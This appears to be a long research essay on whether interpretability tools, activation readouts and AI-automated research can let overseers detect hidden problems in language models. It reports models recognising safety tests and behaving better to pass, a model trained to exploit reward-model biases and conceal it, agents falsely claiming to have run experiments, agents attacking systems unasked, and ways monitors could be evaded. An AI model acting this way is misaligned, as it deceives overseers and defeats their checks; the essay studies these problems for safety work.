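*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which needs no second model. Researchers measure how a small change in one layer's activation affects the model's final layer, at that token and later ones. Averaging these measurements over a thousand texts gives one fixed matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix, then applying the model's usual conversion from activations to words, gives every word a score. The top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

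The basic lens is a fixed multiplication, so it can't produce a made-up explanation, but it gives only single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it in October, mainly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

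To estimate how often the model was aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if at least one description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rate as 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% on a well-known coding benchmark. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, it was under 1%.

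One flagged description in 50 is a low threshold for counting a response as aware. If the grader had wrongly flagged one description in 290 at random, 16% of responses would have met it. The comparison with ordinary conversations is therefore better evidence than the percentages alone, because random errors would have raised the percentages for both.

The developers also tried to change the model's awareness of being tested by steering its activations, using the difference between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched prompt. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected. They then had Claude make the prompts in 11 tests more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone who had just made it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

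However, the method missed some obvious cases. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it in writing. Even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but doubt that the checks identify it as a belief. The state might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format, which the realistic rewrites would also have changed. Steering is a somewhat better check because it started from a statement about testing, but it may have added the topic of testing without the belief. Two transcripts in the comparison group also suggest that the topic can be present without the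 belief, since they came from real coding sessions and the method flagged them because the users were designing tests.

In some safety tests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Whether or not we call this state a belief, its effect on the model's behaviour matters most for interpreting the test.

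### Looking for a planted flaw

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. The model had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover what connected the model's odd habits.

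Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. When it could search the text from the first stage of training, it often found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

The result also depended on choosing the right layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not of their common cause. The developers used a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, but nobody would have that information about an unknown flaw.

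They checked several findings from ordinary Claude models by other means:

| What the descriptions suggested about Opus 4.6 | Corroboration |
|---|---|
| It planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" | Changing the plan to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time |
| An early version answered an English message in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | Researchers found training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers |
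| It ignored a calculator's false result because it had already worked out the answer | An attribution graph showed a stronger link to the earlier answer |
| Asked for an odd number, it gave an even one because the prompt rewarded even numbers | Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" made odd answers more common |

For the first and last of these, the researchers edited the description, put the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. The experiment with rewards is more convincing than the one with rhymes, because the edit did not contain the answer it was meant to produce. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

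### Fluent and false

The descriptions contain many errors. One description of the rabbit poem included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means.

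*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. However, another model that read only the description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates about 97–99% of the time.

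Both results are possible because a false detail can still convey something true. If a text is about Korean royal records, a description that names a chronicle the text never mentions is wrong about the chronicle but still conveys the topic. Some of the unsupported claims might also be correct guesses about what the model predicted would come next.

More training may not reduce false claims. Anthropic found that their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as the reconstruction score rose.

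### What reconstruction rewards

Šekrst and Geld argue that this follows from the method, because a description's score depends on how well it identifies an activation, not on whether it explains it. They imagine describing an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part of this description. If so, the second part could be true, false or absent without affecting the score.

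The developers had tested something similar by deleting claims one at a time. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, which suggests the score favours truth to some extent. But removing false claims on the right topic also did more harm than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the score rewards closeness. The test also covered only claims about the text, whereas an overseer mainly wants to know about the model's reasoning.

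Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that narrows this to left or right rules out half the possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so a reconstructor that must give a single answer can do no better than it could without the description. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, a description that says "left or right" lets the reconstructor conclude that the answer is right. This method kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims, though it still doesn't reward truth directly.

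The two models could also develop a private code, with meaning hidden in the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### A black box reading a black box

The verbalizer is a full language model, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of its description. Its developers accept that it could draw conclusions the activation doesn't contain. *Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* describes a related risk that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer as any reader of that text would, without revealing anything about the original model's processing.

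To test whether oracles can recover information that is not in the text, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained on facts about invented people. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for a fact such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some of the missing information, but not reliably.

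*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rebuilds the source text from an activation as an explicit first step, then has a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text. A user can inspect that text, but even an accurate reconstruction does not necessarily show what the original model did with it. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor, for example, may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

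### Reading contents without finding causes

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether readouts of a model's internal activity help explain its behaviour, by asking an AI agent to predict how editing a prompt would change the model's response. In one example, Google's Gemma model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts because two parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

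The agent predicted such effects no better with oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than from the conversation alone. This held for two models under study and three families of predicting model. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour in question. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated this causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This is strong evidence against treating the descriptions as partial explanations, especially as some of that autoencoder's developers co-wrote the study.

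A readout can still lead to a partial explanation. In the calculator case, the readout suggested that the model was using its earlier answer, and the attribution graph then showed part of the mechanism. The readout saved researchers some searching, but it did not provide the evidence about causes.

### Progress towards a full account, or a substitute for it?

Readouts improved quickly between December 2025 and July 2026, though Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and another researcher independently developed a method closely related to Anthropic's. Within a training run, the reconstruction score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. The success rate at finding the planted flaw did jump, but there are too few earlier results to say how many years of progress that represents.

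Readouts can reveal how a network is organised, which is one reason to count this as progress towards a full account. The Jacobian lens helped its developers find a small set of representations that the model can put into words and also uses for complex reasoning. When they suppressed this set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with harder problems.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay about the work on concept decoders, goes further and proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a network's internal structure, such as predicting what happens when researchers intervene in it. It argues that with enough data and computation, such an assistant should come to understand the whole network. Researchers could then extract that understanding by making the assistant pass its information through a form people can read, perhaps logical formulas instead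 of lists of concepts.

The opposing view is that translating a network's activity into text would only move the problem into a second network. As with AlphaFold, people could get excellent predictions without an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activation oracles don't let researchers build cumulative knowledge of mechanisms. Useful readouts can also draw effort away from studying mechanisms, and Anthropic's team has already shifted its focus from mapping them to more applied research.

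The opposing view seems stronger for current tools. A readout needs an activation, which exists only after someone has run the model on a particular input. Even a perfect description of every token would not show what the model would do on untried inputs, which a full account would have to cover. Hidden knowledge sometimes shows up on ordinary prompts, as it did in the search for the planted flaw, but an overseer can't count on that.

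Trained assistants could overcome this limit if their predictions held up in unfamiliar situations, and some early evidence suggests they might. The study of prompt edits also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and their predictions improved even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour gave mixed results.

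## Whether the historical cases are a guide to neural networks

Biologists argued about the genetic code for eight years before an experiment gave them a way in, and scholars had Linear B tablets for half a century before Ventris recognised the name of a harbour. It is tempting to conclude that neural networks will open up just as abruptly once somebody has the right idea. This is an argument by analogy, and it needs at least four premises:

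1. The system has a compact key, meaning a small set of rules that applies throughout it.
2. Researchers have already collected data about the system and put them in order.
3. They can check a proposed reading against evidence they didn't use to produce it.
4. The system stays the same while they study it.

| | Genetic code | Linear B | Protein folding | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact key | Yes, 64 entries | Yes, 87 signs and a known language | None that people can state | Unknown |
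| Ordered data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Complete, but without agreed units |
| Independent check | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the final shape | Only for some behaviours |
| Stays the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each model does, but new ones replace it |

A compact key lets people read a large text without summarizing it. The codon table fits into about 35 bytes, while a human genome takes up around 750 megabytes, yet the table lets biologists read every gene by the same rule. Ventris's sound values likewise worked on tablets he had never seen.

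Protein folding had no such key. AlphaFold's rules, if it has any, are spread over millions of parameters that nobody can read. A field can therefore suddenly get better at prediction without a key, but the two fields that suddenly gained an explanation both had one. Two cases are very few, but the pattern makes sense, because without a common rule, explaining one part of a system helps little with the next.

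The genetic code scores only "partly" on data because the decisive result came from a new experiment rather than an archive. Neural networks seem to score better, since researchers can record every weight and activation. But Linear B scholars also needed Bennett's list of which marks were the same sign, and interpretability has no equivalent. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to describe how circuits might survive or die out during training, but came to think that defining a circuit was the harder problem.

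The comparison between networks and the historical cases is weakest on stability. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can study them for decades, but by then developers will be using something else. Monitoring tools may also make the newer models harder to read. If developers keep the version of a model in which a tool finds the fewest problems, they will tend to select models whose problems the tool misses. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* treats this as a limit on how useful such tools can become, and another warns that in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts. Nothing like this happened in the historical cases, where the clay tablets Ventris studied, for example, did not change because he could read them.

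### A worm with 302 neurons

People remember these three cases because they ended in success, which makes them a biased sample. A fairer sample would include systems that researchers recorded in great detail and still could not explain. The best-known example is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

Sydney Brenner, who had helped to show that codons have three bases, began studying the worm *C. elegans* in the 1960s, partly because its nervous system was small enough to map completely. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner published the map in 1986, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They had cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre from one picture to the next. They found 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron releases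 a substance that affects another), 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles.

The wiring was useful straight away for simple behaviours. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to work out how the worm moves away from a light touch. They picked out likely neurons from the wiring, used a laser to kill the cells that would have grown into them, and watched how the worms reacted. The resulting circuit has six touch receptors, five pairs of connecting neurons and 69 neurons that drive muscles, and it would count as a good partial explanation in neural network research.

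The wiring map did not lead to a breakthrough in understanding the rest of the worm's behaviour. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also leaves out signals that travel without a synapse. Francesco Randi and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They switched on neurons one at a time with light, recorded how others responded, and collected results for 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of all possible pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, and some signals passed between neurons with no direct connection.

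So the worm is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The 1986 map is like a list of which weights in a network are not zero, without their values, whereas interpretability researchers have all the values. Later work on the fruit fly suggests that the missing information matters and that researchers can sometimes infer it. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the measured wiring of part of the fly's visual system, and set the unknown connection strengths by training it to detect motion. Its neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. Knowing the circuit's purpose as well as its wiring allowed predictions that the worm's wiring alone did not.

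### A microprocessor that engineers already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Hobbyists had already photographed the chip and built an exact simulation from its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could record every one of its 3,510 transistors, with no missing data. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

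In one test, they disabled each transistor in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study patients with damage to different parts of the brain. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in another 1,560. The remaining 385 transistors affected only one or two games. None of them is specific to a game. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and one game can depend on an operation that the others don't need. A careless researcher could therefore misread the results as evidence that some transistors are specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

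Other methods did slightly better. A statistical analysis of the whole chip's activity picked out the clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. But none of the methods revealed that small groups of transistors form logic gates, and that gates form larger units that store and add numbers. Jonas and Kording could be sure of this because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked.

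The chip meets all four premises. Its compact key is a few standard logic gates, the data are complete, the right answer is available and the chip never changes. The methods still failed, so the premises are not enough for a breakthrough. Researchers also need to look for the right kind of part. The hobbyists could understand sections of the same chip because they knew what a logic gate looked like.

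We should not read too much into this one study. Video games are complicated behaviours, and a patient experimenter would probably have fed the chip simple programs first. Interpretability researchers also have methods that neuroscientists lack, such as replacing an activation with one from a different input. But the test's design is valuable, and researchers have since built versions of it for neural networks. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a network built like a language model. Researchers can then try a method on a network whose algorithm they already know. A method that fails there deserves little trust on a commercial model, although success is weaker evidence, because networks that have learned from data may be much messier.

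### The case against a compact key

Large networks may have no equivalent of the logic gate, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study through fronts and pressure systems rather than single molecules. In such systems, a huge number of weak interactions produce behaviour that is hard to trace to any one part.

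Their most concrete argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem long ago. A shorter explanation could cover the main patterns, but it would leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

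This argument is strong against a short full account but much weaker against a compact key. Even an explanation a thousand times smaller than a one-terabyte model would be a gigabyte of text, which would take someone more than a year to read without stopping. But the codon table is tiny, and biologists use it to read a huge genome piece by piece. A network could similarly have billions of parts and simple rules for reading them. Hinton's point has the same limit, since researchers could recognise a rule in a trained network that programmers might fail to think of themselves. The hand-built curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a small example.

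Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but on a different set of texts it responded most strongly to something else. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answered multiple-choice questions. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. These cases show how easily researchers can mistake a partial pattern for a rule. They leave open whether there is no rule or the researchers were looking at the wrong parts, and the microprocessor study shows that the two can be hard to tell apart.

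The evidence since May 2025 is mixed for Hendrycks and Hiscott's view. The 2026 studies of single neurons suggest that individual neurons are easier to interpret than Hendrycks and Hiscott believed. But the two recommended studying patterns across many neurons instead, and readouts, which do roughly this, have improved faster than full explanations.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* has a different reason for doubt, because no person can keep all the detail of a network in mind. The commenter also considers whether someone could give well-supported answers to particular questions about a model without proving them. The difficulty there is practical, since networks contain attention heads that work against one another, and backup heads like those in the 2022 circuit for names.

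An example with made-up numbers shows how this misleads researchers. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and head B responds to A by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. If researchers switch A off, B no longer subtracts anything and a backup head adds 1.5. The total falls by only half a point, so A appears to contribute half a point instead of 3.

### What exact experiments add

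The main reply is that networks are much easier to experiment on than anything in nature. Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) observes that a network is a closed, deterministic system that people designed and built. It should therefore be easier to understand than an organism, and biologists haven't given up on understanding organisms. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that biologists work with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can observe everything inside a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

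Potts's point about design seems overstated. Engineers design a network's layout and training procedure, but not the learned strategies that researchers want to explain. People designed every part of the microprocessor, but that didn't help anyone who studied it without using the design.

The argument about access is much stronger. In the example with head A, researchers could freeze every other head at its earlier value and then switch A off, and the total would fall by the full 3 points. No biologist can keep the activity of a worm's other 301 neurons fixed while changing one. Freezing the other heads puts the network into a state it might never reach by itself, but it separates what A contributes from how the rest of the network compensates.

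Even with perfect access to a network's internals, researchers still have to work out which experiments to run. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At a million experiments a second, switching off every possible pair of them on a single prompt would take about ten days, and switching off every set of three would take over 11,000 years. If a hidden behaviour depends on several neurons acting together, researchers will need a theory to narrow the search.

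Some evidence suggests that such a theory could apply widely. Goodfire cites work showing that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, which closely resembles what Nanda and colleagues found in their tiny network for sums with remainders. It also reports that a model trained on DNA represents species in an arrangement that reflects the tree of life. If different networks keep learning the same solutions, explaining one will make the next easier to explain. But researchers tend to notice and publish tidy solutions, and both of these examples come from subjects with an unusually clear structure.

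Cammarata thinks researchers already have the right unit, the neuron. If neurons are readable, he expects "rapid normal science", in which researchers watch data flow through neurons and circuits and test explanations with large numbers of AI agents. This would be the stage of filling in details after a key step. But it requires his claim about neurons to be true in the strong sense, including for combinations of neurons, and the evidence does not yet show that. The field's record on safety is another reason for caution. Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability in the long run, conceded in 2025 that he could point to no success story in safety. When ChatGPT began flattering users excessively that spring, OpenAI traced and fixed the problem, as far as is publicly known, without identifying any circuit.

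### When AI agents do the research

Automated research is the largest difference between interpretability and the historical cases. Nirenberg and ten colleagues took about a year to make and test the 64 triplets, and going much faster would have required more trained biochemists. Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked full-time on interpretability, but if AI agents can do this work, the number of trained people will no longer limit how fast it gets done.

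Agents already do a good deal of this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, describes agents that use the field's methods as tools. Asked whether a model's activations reveal a person's gender, for example, an agent can find the best layers and token positions and run the analysis without human help. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a more autonomous agent that chooses which features look worth explaining, then tests and revises its explanations. Agents also wrote Goodfire's neuron descriptions and searched for Anthropic's planted flaw.

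An agent can sometimes achieve these results without understanding anything about a network's internals. According to the survey, some agents rely entirely on a model's behaviour, and activation oracles have given agents no clear advantage. An agent that discovers a concealed objective by questioning the model has done something useful, but it has not contributed to a full account of the network's internals.

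Mathematics shows how fast automated research can move. In December 2026 djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. The earlier average was less than one a year, so this is a discontinuity of at least 34 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the rate rose at least seventyfold. Bergal's estimate for notable conjectures would imply about one solution every year and a half among 100 problems.

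The jump seemed less abrupt to anyone following the models. As djbinder recounts, people were mocking the models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In the middle of 2025 they matched the world's best school pupils in a mathematics competition, and on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Counting only the famous problems solved would have missed most of this progress.

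If the pace of interpretability research rose by a similar amount, progress that would have looked gradual over a human career could look like a single jump. At seventy times the pace, work like filling in the codon table, which took biologists about five years, would take less than a month. Missing ideas would also arrive sooner. In the earlier example of ten independent problems, the average wait for the last solution would fall from 293 years to about four.

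### Explanations without a proof checker

Whether that speed transfers depends largely on how researchers can recognise a correct answer. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer can check every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once. In *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 counted 372 groups of related results in 17 areas, about 60% of them with a Lean version.

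Some problems don't even need a proof, because a program can test any proposed solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems of this kind. One asks for a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Such a grid is extremely hard to find, but a computer can check one almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

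With an exact check, agents can make any number of bad attempts without any being accepted. If agents proposed 10,000 explanations for some behaviour of a network, all wrong because the problem was too hard for them, a proof checker would reject every one. A test that wrongly accepts 1% would pass about 100, and running more agents would increase that number. The search that found a circuit for a nonsense task in OpenAI's sparse models shows that this is a real danger.

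Agents already do better than people at some safety research where a good measure exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the model's benchmark scores to improve the method. The best agents did better than twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used, so the improvement didn't come merely from exploiting the original benchmark.

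Chen and colleagues chose this case because it was favourable, with a benchmark to decide whether a method worked. They contrast it with tasks where people have to judge the result and may miss an agent's errors. Much of interpretability consists of such tasks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that agents' explanations are open-ended, differ from one run to the next and often have no known right answer to compare with. Agreement with a published human explanation can look reassuring and still hide problems. For example, the model behind the agent may have read the publication during training.

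Agents can check one another's work to some extent. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a system that tests whether automated research follows its own plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. It also describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that switch off parts of a network) when the code showed otherwise. A person can catch that kind of error by reading the code, but it is harder to notice when a real experiment doesn't support the conclusion. According to the talk, nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the agents that check the research.

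*Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more optimistic, arguing that automated progress in interpretability is likely because researchers can verify at least some of it automatically. That seems right for measures such as how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, and agents could probably raise those scores very quickly. But a higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate explanation. Researchers found that as natural language autoencoders improved at reconstruction, their explanations did not contain fewer false claims.

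Researchers can write proofs about neural networks too. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to pick the largest number in a short list, and proved that the networks would be right at least a certain share of the time. Checking every possible list gives an exact answer but takes a lot of computation. Knowing how a network worked allowed much shorter proofs, and a more accurate understanding gave a better guarantee. Such proofs are close to what automated research needs, because a computer can check them and a short proof is evidence of understanding. But small errors in the explanation added up, which Gross and colleagues identified as a main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

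Deciding what to prove is harder. The claim "this network picks the largest number" is easy to state exactly, but nobody knows how to write "this model has no concealed goal" as a mathematical statement, so even an AI that could prove anything would have no statement to prove. Finding the right definitions may therefore be some of the most valuable work in interpretability, and it can't be checked automatically.

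The mathematicians' experience also suggests that understanding can lag behind correct answers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton expected that checking and digesting the results he cared about would take months, and Nicholas Williams wrote that the final aim must always be human understanding. Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026), citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 within a day. Mathematicians can rely on a machine-checked theorem before they understand its proof, but overseers can't yet rely on an AI's explanation of another AI in this way. The time people need to examine such an explanation will therefore limit how suddenly it becomes useful.

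The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* offer a small test of whether AI's speed in mathematics carries over to explaining neural networks. They are tiny, and ARC's standard gives an exact measure of success. Yet the network with 432 parameters still appears to be unexplained almost a year after ARC published it, even though AI solved 32 famous problems in the same months. This is only weak evidence that the speed doesn't carry over, since AI companies have probably put far more computation into mathematics. If agents do bring a sudden advance in explaining trained networks, it should show up on these small ones well before it reaches a commercial language model.

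## Planning alignment work around uncertain progress

AI companies must decide now which safety plans will rely on interpretability, without knowing whether it will advance gradually or suddenly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the few people to have given dates for such a plan. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of AI models.

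### A race with dates

Amodei argued that nobody can rule out harmful behaviour by knowing how a model was trained, and that testing from outside helps less with deception than with other faults. He compared testing for deception this way to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He also thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to have no idea how such systems worked.

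Amodei wanted a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, such as lying, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safety training. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might check whether a treatment is working. He said he would bet strongly on a scan of this kind within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had the more modest goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

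If these dates are right, interpretability would at best catch up with AI in 2027, and the full scan would come years too late. Amodei therefore also looked for ways to gain time. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it for interpretability.

Anthropic had not reached its goal by early December 2026. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, leaving the company either a few weeks or about a year. Lindsey wrote in December that the team's monitoring tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AI agents that could not search the training data usually missed a planted flaw, even with the best readout. The goal is also hard to score because nobody has a list of the problems in a commercial model, so nobody can tell whether a tool has found most of them.

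In February 2026 Anthropic set a smaller target, now archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). By 1 October, its assessments of new models were to use interpretability to add meaningful evidence beyond what behavioural tests provide. The company had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, compared with high confidence in the other parts, and warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

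Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, had used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. But the company had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it intended. It also did not say how often interpretability revealed something that behavioural tests missed, which would be the best measure of whether it met the goal.

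Meanwhile, the date by which this understanding would be needed was getting closer. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, writes that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

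In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

In the 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the race was "not an all-or-nothing matter" because every advance in interpretability makes problems easier to diagnose. This is true of only some uses of interpretability.

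Each improvement in understanding makes faults easier to find. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted it, the misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. The researchers understood very little of the model's internals and corrected the problem only partly, but without this work the 0% rate would have looked like a success.

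Even small gains in understanding can help an auditor. Several features may have almost identical labels when only one drives the behaviour under investigation. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change a model's answer. On their scale, 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when it also saw which words the feature promoted and which later features it influenced. In a group of five, this moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4. Ten groups is a small sample, but an improvement of this size would save an auditor some experiments.

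Lindsey notes that investigating an incident often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Here too, an investigator who can answer only some questions about this is better off than one who can answer none.

Ruling out deception is different, because it requires a tool to pass a high threshold. Nanda has argued that failing to find misalignment is weak evidence of its absence. His post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* appears in a list of critiques in *Reverse engineering*, part of an online review of AI safety research. How weak the evidence is depends on how likely the tool was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose that one model in ten has a concealed goal and that the tool never gives a false alarm. The middle column below assumes a separate set of 20 known faults:

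| Chance of detecting a problem that exists | Faults found out of 20 | Chance that a model which passes has a concealed goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% |
| 15% | 3 | 8.6% |
| 60% | 12 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 18 | 1.1% |
| 99% | About 20 | 0.1% |

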